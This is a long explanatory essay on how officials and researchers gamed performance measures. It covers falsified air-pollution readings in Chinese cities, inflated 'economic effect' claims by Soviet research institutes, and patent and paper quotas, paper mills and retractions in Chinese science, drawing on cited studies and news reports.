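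Ghanem and Zhang looked for this kind of cheating in confidential daily data from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. They used a test by the economist McCrary, which compares how often readings fall just below and just above a limit. The invented figures below show how the test works for a limit of 150 micrograms.

| PM10 reading | Days, honest reports | Days, half the near misses altered | Days, real cuts in pollution |
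|---|---|---|---|
| 140–145 | 104 | 104 | 130 |
| 145–150 | 100 | 148 | 110 |
| 150–155 | 96 | 48 | 90 |
| 155–160 | 92 | 92 | 70 |
| Height at 150, projected from below | 98 | 170 | 100 |
| Height at 150, projected from above | 98 | 26 | 100 |

The last two rows continue the trend on each side up to the limit. With honest reports, the two projections meet at 98. When officials move 48 days across the limit, the projections are 170 and 26. The test takes the difference between their logarithms, ln 26 − ln 170, which is about −1.9 here and zero for the other two columns. It then divides this difference by its margin of error, so a stronger test result means more confidence that there is a break, but not necessarily more cheating.

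The last column shows why real cuts in pollution should pass the test. Some cities closed factories temporarily to gain blue-sky days, which Ghanem and Zhang do not count as manipulation. A closure can bring many days below the limit, but readings still vary with the weather, so a city can't hold them at exactly 149.

The test found a suspicious break in PM10 at 61 cities and none at 50. Chance alone would produce such a break at about five or six cities. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. The test found no such evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely kept a city from recording a blue-sky day. *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2012) also found a break at 100 in the published index for 37 large cities.

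Ghanem and Zhang compared pairs of similar cities on days with similar weather. Suspicious reports were more common when the wind was weak and visibility was good. Weak wind kept pollution over the city, and good visibility gave residents less reason to doubt a report of low pollution.

The number of altered days in Beijing seems to have been modest. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that officials manipulated between 4 and 16.8 percent of the city's reported blue-sky days each year. If Beijing reported 250 in a year, that would be between 10 and 42 days. But these methods are designed to detect cheating around the limit. They would miss a city that subtracted 50 micrograms from every reading, because the whole pattern would shift without a break at the limit.

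### Taking the reporter out of the measurement

In 2012 China began sending readings from city air monitors directly to the central government in real time. Local environmental bureaus had previously collected the data and passed them on without any outside check. The PM10 instruments stayed the same, but software now compared readings from nearby stations for inconsistencies. The government told 74 cities to join by 1 January 2013, another 116 by 1 January 2014 and the remaining 177 by November 2014.

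*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) used the different starting dates to measure the earlier under-reporting. It compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each city switched. Reported PM10 jumped by about 35 micrograms, or 35 percent of the average after the switch. Satellite measurements of how much sunlight the haze blocked showed no jump, and monitors at US consulates in five Chinese cities showed no significant jump, so the air itself had probably not become dirtier.

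Many cities switched in January, when pollution is at its worst, and officials might have chosen dates that hid earlier false reporting. Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for season and weather, and separately examined the 84 cities that switched on the government's deadline, where the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. They also compared cities that switched on 1 January 2013 with cities that had another year to wait. Reported pollution in the first group was still roughly 24 to 32 percent higher up to a year later. The new system required more hours of data per day, but this could not account for the jump.

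After automation took the data out of officials' control, average reported pollution rose and the bunching at official limits disappeared. The instruments had not changed, so most of the missing pollution must have been removed between the monitor and the report. The bunching tests had found only part of the problem, because the average would hardly have risen if officials had only lowered a few days' readings to get them under the limit.

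Cheating varied greatly from city to city. Of the 74 cities with good enough data to examine separately, 33 had a statistically significant jump, and 12 had jumps of more than 75 micrograms. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to under-report more.

### Cotton, water and clean air around the monitor

Direct transmission stops officials from editing a reading after the instrument has taken it. They can still change the air that reaches the instrument.

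In February 2016 an air monitoring station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an moved to a university rooftop. The head of the district's monitoring unit used the move to get a key and memorise the password. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that he and three subordinates tampered with the equipment 28 times by early March, mainly by stuffing it with cotton. He testified that the director of the district's environmental bureau had told them to do "whatever it takes" to lower the readings. His subordinates later deleted surveillance footage.

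Readings from neighbouring stations exposed the tampering. Between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, the station's PM10 reading fell from 361 to 213, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361, according to InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*. The national monitoring centre noticed the low figures during an audit. In June 2017 a court convicted five people of disrupting a computer system and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. The director, who argued that he had only acquiesced, received 19 months. A 41 percent fall in three hours is easy to spot, so this case gives little idea of how often officials made smaller reductions without being caught.

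Officials used water to settle the dust at air monitoring stations in Jiangxi and Henan. *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (Li, 2018) reports that a truck driver lost their job afterward and that the environment ministry admitted it lacked effective punishments for interfering with monitors. Factories also altered data from the automatic monitors that the government required them to install. In early 2017, inspectors checked 8,500 businesses in 18 northern cities and found that more than 3,100 had done so, according to Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017).

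Cities can also lower a monitor's pollution reading without falsifying it, by cleaning only the air nearby. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used satellite data in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* to compare areas near automated stations with areas farther away. After automation, pollution within 3 kilometres of a monitor was 3.2 percent lower than in unmonitored areas. The effect on whole cities was small and not statistically significant.

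Yang and colleagues found 121 official documents from 72 cities that openly ordered measures near monitors, such as traffic restrictions, dust suppression and limits on coal. Industrial activity near the monitors also fell, and humidity rose, which is consistent with cities spraying water. The gap between monitored and unmonitored areas was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation. Apparently, some officials who could no longer falsify the readings focused on cleaning the air in the few square kilometres around the monitors. This is distorted effort more than false reporting, since the monitors correctly measure air that no longer represents the city.

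#### Hiring the firm that runs the monitor

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from cities and hired six private firms to run them. It divided the country into 12 lots, gave each firm two, and paid the operating costs itself so that the firms would not depend on local governments. But cities could still hire the same firms for other work, such as running extra stations in industrial zones.

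In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) examined contracts from 2015 to 2018 between cities and firms that did business with each other at least once. In 2015, a city and firm in this group had a 12.5 percent chance of signing a contract in a given quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by about 17 percentage points more for firms that ran the city's monitors than for other firms. This additional increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

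After a city signed such a contract, its stations reported less pollution, but satellite readings did not change. Local authorities also punished fewer air polluters within 15 kilometres of the stations. By a rough calculation, collusion in these cities cancelled between 65 and 130 percent of any improvement from the reform.

This is strong circumstantial evidence, but Fisman and colleagues did not observe any bargains. Their satellite figures cover a radius of 10 kilometres around each station and follow ground readings only loosely. A clean-up confined to within 3 kilometres of a station would affect 9 percent of that area, so the satellites could miss it. But the cities would have to time their clean-ups to coincide with the contracts, and it would be odd for them to punish fewer nearby polluters at the same time.

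#### Samples that nobody took

Some measurements still depend on a person going to the right place. In September 2026 state television followed a firm from Shanxi province that was supposed to test groundwater at wells in seven villages. Its staff acted out the sampling procedure, then filled the bottles with drinking water from villagers' homes. The firm reported that every sample passed. Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) reported in *表演式采样、伪造数据？* that a firm in Jiangxi played white noise in an office and recorded it as noise from a building site.

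Such fraud is common enough that authorities punished 1,968 monitoring firms between October 2022 and December 2024. New regulations in January 2026 allowed authorities to ban offenders from the industry, in some cases for life. In September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, still called fraud by these firms a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026).

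That month the ministry, the police, the market regulator, prosecutors and the country's highest court issued a joint notice calling for software to detect abnormal data and for rewards to informants, as Xinhua reported. Software can probably catch a station that reads 213 when its neighbours read 361. It is less likely to catch clean tap water labelled as groundwater, because the result looks plausible, so the authorities need an informant who saw where the water came from.

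## How Soviet research institutes met their innovation targets on paper

The finished studies, new designs and expected savings that a Soviet research institute reported were much harder to check than a delivery of steel, which the buyer could weigh. Most applied research took place in institutes and design bureaus that belonged to industrial ministries but were separate from the factories. An institute handed over drawings or a prototype, and a factory was supposed to put the result into production. Officials called this step *vnedrenie*, or implementation. In 1971 Leonid Brezhnev told a party congress that it was the weakest link between science and industry.

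### What institutes were paid for

For many years, Soviet research institutes fulfilled their plans by spending their budgets. *Science Policy* (Cocks, 1980), a study for the US National Science Foundation, found that the main measure later became the number of completed projects. It was still unclear what counted as one project and when it was complete, so an institute could split one study into three and report three completions.

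Institutes also had good reason to choose safe, minor topics, because they might not solve a hard problem by the deadline. Ya. Kolotyrkin, a member of the Academy of Sciences, complained that an institute could fulfil its plans every year "without contributing anything to technical progress." Such an institute could truthfully report that it had finished its easy projects, so this was distorted effort more than false reporting.

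Bonuses came from several funds. One, equal to 2 or 3 percent of an institute's wages, rewarded good work, punctual completion and results that found a practical use, though practical use was generally not required. A second, equal to 4 to 10 percent of wages, paid bonuses according to the money an innovation was supposed to save.

The state owned inventions and paid their inventors a separate lump sum of up to 20,000 rubles if somebody used the idea. Smaller suggestions for improving efficiency earned between 10 and 5,000 rubles.

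### How the "economic effect" worked

Soviet officials called the calculated saving from an innovation its "economic effect". In its basic form, the formula was:

Economic effect = [(C₁ + 0.15K₁) − (C₂ + 0.15K₂)] × N

C is the cost of making one unit, K is the capital needed per unit of annual output, and N is the planned number of units a year. Subscript 1 refers to the old product and 2 to the new one. The 0.15 is a yearly charge of 15 percent on capital, the rate in the official 1977 method. This charge stopped an institute from claiming a saving that the factory could get only by buying very expensive machinery.

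Suppose an old pump costs 100 rubles to make and requires 40 rubles of capital, while a new one costs 90 rubles and requires 60. With the 15 percent capital charge, the old pump costs 106 rubles and the new one 99, so each new pump saves 7 rubles. If the factory plans to make 10,000 a year, the economic effect is 70,000 rubles.

The institute can improve this figure by comparing its pump with an even older model that costs 110 rubles, or by assuming that factories will make 30,000 pumps. The table uses an invented bonus rate of 5 percent. Under the real scale, the percentage fell as savings grew, so bonuses would have risen less steeply than in the table.

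| Assumptions | Saving per pump (rubles) | Pumps per year | Economic effect (rubles) | Bonus (rubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, realistic volume | 7 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 3,500 |
| Older model as baseline | 17 | 10,000 | 170,000 | 8,500 |
| Optimistic volume | 7 | 30,000 | 210,000 | 10,500 |
| Both | 17 | 30,000 | 510,000 | 25,500 |
| Factory makes only ten pumps | 7 | 10 | 70 | 3.50 |

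The institute can earn seven times the bonus it would get for honest reporting, before anyone has made a pump and without forging any numbers. Its choice of an older model for comparison might be defensible if some factories still make that model, and its high forecast might just be optimism.

A later check would expose the inflated volume, but Cocks found that officials rarely calculated an innovation's actual savings. They based most bonuses on the projections. The Ministry of Electrical Equipment tried to correct this in a reform that began in 1969. Gustafson (1981) reports in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, a RAND Corporation study, that the ministry's new rules tied bonuses to savings in actual series production and withheld them until output reached the planned level. This should have stopped institutes from profiting from pumps that were never made. It would not have corrected a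 flattering baseline, because the old model's cost doesn't depend on how many new pumps the factory makes.

A factory could do best by endorsing an innovation and then making as little of it as possible. Production workers could receive 25 to 40 percent of the bonus for an innovation, so they too gained from a high estimate. But retooling disrupted normal output, on which their main bonuses depended. One Soviet specialist estimated that introducing new equipment returned 55 percent less than continuing to make old products. Berliner, in *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), calculated that the special bonuses for innovation generally did not make up for the loss.

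### What counted as new

According to Gustafson, most of the innovations Soviet officials reported were designs that factories never made more than ten copies of. Some of these were real innovations, since the country needed only a few of its largest generators. But a prototype of an ordinary machine tool is of little use to industry if nobody manufactures it.

Official records of implementation didn't always distinguish lasting use from a single trial. The Soviet journal *Vnedrennye izobreteniya* ("Implemented Inventions") published notices of the first use of inventions, which Martens (1991) used to measure innovation. These notices are better evidence than a count of inventors' certificates, because somebody at least reported using the invention, but they don't show how long a factory kept using it.

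The rules also rewarded novelty for its own sake. From the late 1960s the government set up science-production associations, which put an institute and a factory under one management. An association that made the same product for more than three years lost half of the product's contribution to its bonus funds, so it had a reason to bring out a slightly altered model in the fourth year. Pricing also gave it a reason to exaggerate how new a product was. A minor improvement got a price close to the old model's, while a "radically new" product got a temporary price that covered its planned cost plus a profit of 10 to 20 percent.

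Designers had reason to avoid standard parts because they earned more if their drawings were "original" and called for special equipment, and their superiors judged some designs by how much the finished structure cost. Cocks blames these rules for the large number of one-off and small-batch products in Soviet machine building. The designs really were new, and this made the machines more expensive.

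#### New labels for old workshops

In 1968 the Soviet leadership ordered ministries to build enough test facilities by 1972 to test every new design within a year. Between the mid-1960s and 1975, the number of these facilities at factories rose from 2,334 to more than 5,000, and their staff from 565,100 to 1.4 million. Yet Soviet specialists still complained that there was nowhere to test new products.

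Gustafson suspected that many of the new facilities were ordinary factory workshops that managers had relabelled to meet the deadline. Only 18.5 percent of the employees did research or experimental engineering, which is consistent with this. But ministries about to miss their output plans also took over real test facilities for routine production, which would lower the percentage too. According to some Soviet studies, institutes lost half of their test capacity this way.

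#### The Quality Mark

The Ministry of Electrical Equipment also rated its products every three years, and the best received a Quality Mark that let the factory charge more for them. The share of the ministry's output with the mark rose from 12.2 percent in 1968 to 43.5 percent in 1978.

Customers sat on the rating commissions, but they depended on the ministry for supplies and so had little reason to offend it. The commissions also had to rate 2,000 to 3,000 new products a year. They judged one-off products from the drawings, before anyone had built them, and mass-produced goods from samples off the production line. Gustafson considered the combined percentage almost meaningless for this reason. Some of the improvement was probably real, since American specialists who visited the ministry's plants saw major progress in large generators.

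The ministry also reported that hardly any finished research now went unused. That claim is hard to reconcile with its spending. In 1975 less than 15 percent of the main research fund went to its factories to start producing new designs, and almost all the rest went to research and design. Gustafson thought older factories were probably making small batches just to meet the new innovation targets.

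A factory could also have signed a document confirming implementation as a favour, perhaps in return for technical help from the institute. This would resemble the non-goods transaction in potatoes, but it would have been safer because nobody was relying on it for food. The incentives make such exchanges plausible but do not show how often they happened.

### How many results reached production

Soviet specialists published several estimates of how much completed research industry actually used.

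| Type of research | Share that reached use |
|---|---|
| Independent institutes | 15% |
| Science-production associations | 40–50%, in some cases 80–90% |
| Projects without careful testing | 15–20% |
| Projects with careful testing | more than 50% |

Cocks reports the first two figures and Gustafson the other two. In both sources, most results that came from independent institutes or lacked proper testing went unused, but the figures do not prove that joint management or testing caused the difference. If managers tested only their most promising projects, those projects would have succeeded more often even without testing.

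The figures for the associations are particularly doubtful. The institute and the factory answered to the same director, who could gain by reporting that one had used the other's work. Most of the evidence came from individual associations, often the showpieces. Some associations hardly existed outside the organisation chart. Siberian executives who visited Leningrad to learn from its associations found three separate bookkeeping departments next door to one another.

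A result could go unused even when the research was good and the report was true. Soviet scientists developed an advanced method for continuous steel casting, and Japanese companies built two plants under Soviet licence, but the Soviet steel ministry had still not introduced the method at home. Institutes of the Academy of Sciences, which did much of the best work, were also organisationally distant from industrial test and production facilities. Kassel and Campbell (1980) concluded in *The Soviet Academy of Sciences and Technological Development* that this distance held back advanced technology.

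### Customers who could refuse

Military research had a better reputation. One likely reason is that the armed forces kept representatives at their contractors' plants, demanded changes after field tests and rejected poor work, whereas civilian factories usually had to take what their suppliers offered.

But military projects also got the best scientists, scarce materials and the attention of political leaders. According to Gustafson, some Western researchers thought this high priority was enough to explain the military's success, while others gave more credit to methods such as enforceable contracts and competition between early designs. If priority was the main cause, civilian industry could not have copied the results, because the state cannot put everything first.

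The Ministry of Electrical Equipment offers a civilian comparison. Its large generators came close to the best in the world, while its consumer goods were undistinguished, although the same reform covered both. The generators had one powerful buyer, the Ministry of Power. The Elektrosila works in Leningrad could run a 1,200-megawatt generator at full load before delivery, so a false claim about such a machine would not have lasted long. The generator plants also had long experience, foreign customers and some domestic competition, so the buyer was only part of the reason for their success.

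A project to make grinding machines for miniature ball bearings had to pass a serious test. The bearings had military uses, including in missile guidance, and the Soviet Union had been buying the machines from an American firm, Bryant. Officials in Moscow doubted that Soviet engineers could match them. By about 1974 a Leningrad factory had six machines ready for inspection: two Bryants, two exact copies and two of Soviet design. A commission from Moscow tried all six, and they all worked. The factory then built ten more over two years, largely by hand. Production reached 209 machines in 1978 and 234 in 1979, far more than the handful usually made. This account comes mostly from the people who built the machines, so it may be too flattering, but they had to satisfy sceptics who could go on buying from abroad.

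High priority seems to have worked less well without a strong customer. The government put great effort into computers from the mid-1960s and produced machines that could run IBM software, but by 1981 the Soviet Union had still not caught up with the leading countries. Gustafson attributes this partly to poor relations between manufacturers and users, who often could not get adequate servicing or software.

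Even the army could not prevent every false report. In 1943 the Chelyabinsk tank factory counted tanks it finished in October towards its September plan. Driving and firing a tank can show that it works, but not when it was finished. The army also needed tanks urgently, so it had little to gain from refusing a late one.

The state did not always welcome institutions that depended on willing customers. In 1966 a few young scientists in Novosibirsk founded Fakel ("Torch"), a firm with no budget or paid staff that solved technical problems for enterprises under contract. By June 1970 it had earned 3.5 million rubles from 263 contracts and claimed to have saved its clients 35 million. The earnings are better evidence of its usefulness than the savings, which were calculated and deserve the same suspicion as those the institutes reported, because clients chose to pay for the work. Fakel came under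 political attack and closed in May 1971. Seventeen years later the president of the Academy of Sciences, Guri Marchuk, proposed letting scientists form cooperatives to take on research assignments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Reprograms Its Scientists to Get Results* (1988).

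## Patent and paper quotas in Chinese science

Soviet inventors received a lump sum only if somebody used their idea, whereas Chinese local governments have paid for patent applications and Chinese universities have paid for published papers. Officials can count applications and papers without understanding them, so people have met quotas by applying for patents on inventions nobody needs and, in the worst cases, by making up experiments.

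### From a national plan to a patent application

China's patent office set its first explicit growth target, 14 percent a year, in 2001. Most provincial targets followed in 2005 and 2006. About 60 percent of provinces aimed for growth of 10 to 15 percent and another 15 percent aimed for 20 percent, according to *Year-End Rush and Career Tournament* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025). *China's government-set patent targets and performance indicators* (Prud'homme, 2012) counted more than ten national patent targets and more than 150 provincial and municipal ones, most due by 2015.

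China later set a national target of 12 invention patents per 10,000 people by 2020, according to Landslide (2022), an American Bar Association magazine. For a country of 1.4 billion people, that means about 1.7 million patents. A city of 5 million would need 6,000 to meet the same rate.

To meet patent quotas, mayors had to persuade other people to file. *Patent statistics*, by Dang and Motohashi, reports that 29 of 30 provinces had subsidy programmes by 2007. Some paid the applicant's fees at filing and didn't reclaim the money if examiners rejected the application. Others paid a reward once the patent was granted, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 in Tibet.

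The easiest patent to get is a utility model, which usually covers a product's shape or structure. Examiners give it only a preliminary check, which took an average of 6.2 months in 2024, according to Asia IP's *Chinese utility model patents*. An invention patent gets a full examination and usually takes two to three years.

Patent applications in China surge every November and December. China IPR's *The End-of-Year Patenting Rush and Innovation in China* (2021), one co-author's summary of a study in *Nature Biotechnology*, reports that later patents cite these year-end filings less often than others, and that the gap widened after 2000, when patents entered state planning. The study attributes this to the targets. Chen and colleagues think the targets only made an older problem worse. In city data for 1985 to 2019, they found a year-end surge before any target existed, and it was larger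 in cities that ranked low in their province at the end of September. South Korea has a similar surge without a national growth target. If Chen and colleagues are right, abolishing the target would not end the rush, because mayors would still compete for promotion.

Chen and colleagues also found that patent agencies, which prepare applications for a fee, handled a larger share of filings in the last two months of the year. In those months, the agencies' filings were of lower quality than other filings, but not in the rest of the year. One of the four economists received an advertisement from an agency offering a bulk discount for the year-end rush.

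### What a weak patent is worth

Suppose a company wants a utility model for a trivial change to a metal bracket, and an agency charges 2,000 yuan to write the application. The filing fee is another 500 yuan, according to the fee schedule of CNIPA, the national patent office. Under rules that the city of Beijing introduced in 2007, the company could get up to 500 yuan back, so it would still lose at least 2,000 yuan on a useless patent.

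The subsidy could be worth more to somebody who skipped the agency and copied an old application. People who earn less than 60,000 yuan a year now get 85 percent off the fee and pay 75 yuan, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Cross-Referencing Tax Records to Verify Patent Applicant Fee Reduction Eligibility* (2026). At Beijing's 2007 subsidy rate, they could have made a profit of up to 425 yuan per application, though this calculation combines rules from different years. Other subsidies were less generous. Another Beijing scheme, described in Managing IP's *How patent subsidies boost R&D*, paid 150 yuan for a utility model, and only after the patent office had granted it.

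Tax status was worth far more. A company that the government recognises as a high-technology firm pays 15 percent corporate income tax for three years instead of 25 percent. *Losses from Trade* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how officials in one large city scored applicants under rules that took effect in 2008. A firm needed 70 out of 100 points to qualify, and could earn up to 30 points from patents and other intellectual property. One invention patent or six utility models earned the top grade, worth 24 to 30 points. A firm with 50 points from the other categories would therefore qualify with six utility models.

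The average successful firm saved 620,000 yuan a year, or 1.86 million over three years.

| Amounts in yuan | One utility model | Six utility models |
|---|---|---|
| Filing fees | −500 | −3,000 |
| Agency fees (assumed) | −2,000 | −12,000 |
| City subsidy, at most | +500 | +3,000 |
| Average tax saving over three years | 0 | +1,860,000 |
| Result | −2,000 | +1,848,000 |

The table assumes that one patent is too few for a firm to qualify and that the sixth makes it qualify. Many firms would have passed or failed anyway, but a firm near the pass mark had a strong incentive to get six patents from any source.

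A firm didn't have to invent anything, because purchased patents counted as much as its own. Wei and colleagues had the officials' actual scores, which rose with the number of patents but not with later citations or renewals, two common signs of quality. After 2008 the trade in patents grew by 18 percent, and firms that started with fewer than six patents or other rights added the most. Patent quality fell, whether measured by renewals, citations or contribution to productivity.

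Wei and colleagues estimated that the programme cost society 59 cents for every dollar of subsidy. *Mild Government Failure*, a later version by Wei, Xu and colleagues (2023), put the programme's return at −19.7 percent, and at 7.8 percent if officials had been able to recognise a good patent. The two versions may define the loss differently, but their estimates of it are far enough apart that there is more reason to trust the direction of the result than its size.

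### Did the targets make Chinese innovation worse?

In *China's Low-Productivity Innovation Drive*, Ang, Jia and colleagues (2023) used a new measure to assess the novelty of 4.6 million patents filed in China from 1990 to 2014. In 2006 the central government launched a campaign for home-grown innovation and gave local officials patent targets. The researchers conclude that the targets, together with political competition, pushed local governments to put more effort into non-novel patents than novel ones. The total number of patents surged, while the share that were novel fell.

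Other studies found real gains. *Could government lead the way?* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2021) compared provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality, though the effect faded over time. *China's Innovation Boom* (Cheng, Meng and Gao, 2020) found that setting up national technology zones also increased the number and quality of patents. *Investigating the real effect of China's patent surge* (Wu, Lin and Wu) found that large and medium-sized firms with more quality-weighted patents were more productive, although research spending produced fewer patents than in rich countries.

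These results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a province files 100 patents, 30 of them novel, and a few years later files 300, 60 of them novel. The novel share has fallen from 30 to 20 percent, as Ang and colleagues found for the country, but the number of novel patents has doubled. The studies also cover different periods. Lin and colleagues' data begin in 1995, when many firms had never filed a patent, and a subsidy might have led them to patent good inventions they would otherwise have left unprotected. Once those firms were filing, further subsidies would mostly have led to weaker applications.

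Dang and Motohashi estimated that subsidies raised a typical firm's applications by 23 percent and its granted patents by 26 percent. Rewards for granted patents encouraged applicants to narrow their claims. Narrow claims are easier to get past an examiner because they cover very little, but competitors can easily design around them. Dang and Motohashi measured narrowness by counting the nouns in each claim, since every added detail limits what the patent covers. A local government that switched from paying for applications to paying for grants would therefore still have relied on a weak indicator.

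### Abnormal applications

On 13 January 2021 the US patent office warned that raw counts of Chinese patents "risk overstating brand creation and innovation activity", as IPWatchdog's *USPTO Report Puts Chinese Innovation Growth Context* (2021) reports. Two weeks later the Chinese patent office announced the end of subsidies for applications. China IPR's *patent subsidies* notes that the Chinese notice, despite looking like a reply, built on earlier efforts and left some outside incentives to file in place, such as the high-technology tax cut.

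The Chinese patent office also counts "abnormal" applications, which include multiple filings by the same people for what is obviously the same invention. It identified 815,000 in 2021 and 597,000 in 2024, or about 10 percent of 2024 filings, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property* (2025). The share was also roughly 10 percent in 2025. The decline from 2021 to 2024 may mean that fewer people are filing junk applications, but the count also depends on how hard the office looks, and it might not include inventions that are original but worthless.

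| Type of patent | Granted in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 972,000 | −7% |
| Utility model | 1,461,000 | −27% |
| Design | 666,000 | +4% |

These figures come from China IP Law Update's *CNIPA January 2026 Press Conference* (2026) and *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026). The office gave no reason for the decline. Utility models, the easiest patents to get, fell most steeply, which fits the crackdown on abnormal filings and their new examination rules. This is some evidence that the office now accepts a lower total, which would once have counted as a failure under its growth targets.

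In a clean-up in 2026, authorities removed 1.736 million abnormal accounts for electronic applications and more than 6,000 patent agents, National Law Review reports. They also called in universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that had made many abnormal filings. In January 2026 the patent office moved to revoke the licence of an agency whose owner had paid two qualified agents to pose as partners and signed applications in their names without their consent. The office had flagged 213 of the agency's applications as abnormal in a single year.

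### Cash for papers

Around 1990 the physics department of Nanjing University began paying its researchers 25 dollars for each paper in a journal indexed by Web of Science, an international database. The university went on to lead China in such papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied the scheme. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 reward policies from 100 universities, covering 1999 to 2016. The payments ranged from 30 to 165,000 dollars for a single paper.

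By 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was 43,783 dollars, about five times a professor's average annual salary, but few researchers could hope to earn it. The average for *PLOS One*, which accepts far more papers, was 984 dollars, and a researcher could collect that repeatedly. Most policies paid only the first author, so the order of names on a paper also affected who was paid.

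Between 2004 and 2009, a professor at Heilongjiang University reported 279 new crystal structures in a single journal, roughly one a week. He received more than half of the cash the university paid for papers in that period. Nothing in Quan and colleagues' account suggests that the structures were false, so this was distorted effort, like that of the Soviet institutes that chose easy projects they were sure to finish.

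Universities noticed the problem and began to pay by the journal's rank instead of a flat rate. Zhejiang University paid $900 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2002 and nothing in 2015, while its reward for a *Nature* or *Science* paper rose from $6,000 to $45,000. Ordinary universities changed more slowly. In 2016 they paid an average of $1,661 for a *PLOS One* paper, while elite universities paid $401.

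Quan and colleagues did not test whether higher rewards led to more papers or more fraud. Their sample also depended on which documents they could find, and its ordinary universities published more than twice the average for their tier.

### Doctors, paper mills and retractions

Large hospitals count their doctors' publications in performance evaluations, but many doctors have no laboratory. Some borrow one at another institution or hire someone else to do the experiments. From there, a doctor can easily turn to a paper mill, which sells fabricated or ghost-written papers. The doctor gets a publication without taking time off from patients, and the hospital can report one more paper.

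When journals discover such papers, they retract them, publicly withdrawing their support for the findings. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) analyses 46,087 retractions. Authors in China appeared on 65 percent of the retracted papers, but only about 16.5 percent of everything the ten publishers put out.

Two mass clean-ups account for much of this. Paper mills had infiltrated the journals of the publisher Hindawi, which retracted 11,486 papers, or 3.2 percent of its output. IEEE, an engineering society, retracted another 10,094, mostly conference papers, and usually gave little or no explanation. Even without these two publishers, authors in China appear on about 44 percent of retractions, about three times their 15 percent share of publications.

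National averages hide enormous differences between institutions.

| Authors | Share of papers retracted |
|---|---|
| Jining First People's Hospital, 2014–24 | more than 5% |
| Healthcare institutions worldwide, non-coding RNA research | 3.0% |
| Other institutions worldwide, non-coding RNA research | 0.3% |
| All of China | 0.39% |
| All of Saudi Arabia | 0.48% |

Jining First People's Hospital, in Shandong province, had the highest retraction rate in a ranking of institutions by the journal *Nature*, about 50 times the global average, according to VOA's *Why is so much 'academic misconduct' found at Chinese hospitals?*. Seven of the top ten institutions were Chinese hospitals or medical schools, according to the Brazilian science magazine *Pesquisa FAPESP*.

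The figures for non-coding RNA, a type of genetic material that does not carry instructions for proteins, come from *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025), which covers papers from around the world. Healthcare institutions had ten times the retraction rate of other institutions in the field, which suggests that the problem is associated with hospitals as well as with China. Some institutions that published little had rates above 20 percent, although a hospital with five papers reaches 20 percent with a single retraction.

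The national rates are from RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report*, which also lists organisations by their number of retractions. Fifteen of the top 20 are Chinese, led by Jilin University with 789. Jilin is an elite university, but it is also very large and has several hospitals, so its total is a weaker indicator of how common fraud is there than Jining's rate is for Jining.

### Rules against counting papers

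In February 2020 China's education and science ministries told universities and research institutes to stop paying cash for individual papers, and to judge researchers on a few representative works instead of their total number of papers.

The ban did not quickly shut down the paper mills. Hindawi's retractions peaked in 2022 and 2023, and half of all its retracted papers had been out for less than 480 days. Many of them must have appeared after the ministries' announcement, and 87 percent of Hindawi's retracted papers had at least one author in China. Some authors may have ordered their papers before the rules changed, and hospitals could still ask for publications even if nobody paid cash for them. At *PLOS One*'s publisher, the median retracted paper had been out for more than four years before its retraction, so the full record for papers from 2024 and 2025 will not be known for some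 time.

The government has since put more effort into punishing misconduct. It ordered universities to declare their retractions and investigate misconduct, in the first national review of its kind. UKSG's *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* (2024) reports that *Nature* counted more than 17,000 retraction notices for papers with Chinese co-authors from January 2021, when the period under review began. In early 2025 the Supreme People's Court also called on lower courts to act against paper mills. Court action matters because a university can discipline a doctor who buys a paper but has no power over the company that sold it.

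Punishing researchers does not always correct the published record. Jining First People's Hospital punished at least 35 researchers over 15 papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Chinese hospital sanctioned at least 35 scientists for research misconduct* (2022). The hospital was stricter than some of its partner institutions and disciplined everyone on its staff whom it linked to the fraud. But it explicitly told an author to request a retraction for only one of the papers. By September 2022, journals had retracted six of the papers, attached warnings to six more and left three unmarked.

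It is also unclear whether institutions have stopped counting or now count something else. China's plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced the old patent target with one for "high-value" invention patents per 10,000 people. This target is harder to meet with patents on minor items such as brackets, but it is still a quota, and someone has to decide which patents qualify. Officials also have practical reasons to keep counting. Chen and colleagues point out that an invention patent took an average of 966 days from application to grant. Its real quality takes even longer to judge, and the mayor may have changed posts by then.

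### Excellent laboratories in an inflated system

An obvious objection is that China also produces a great deal of first-rate science. In 2022 Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy reported that China had overtaken the United States in its share of the most-cited 1 percent of papers. Citations can be manipulated too, but paper mills alone are unlikely to explain such a lead. In industry, the telecommunications company Huawei was already the world's largest applicant under the international patent treaty in 2008.

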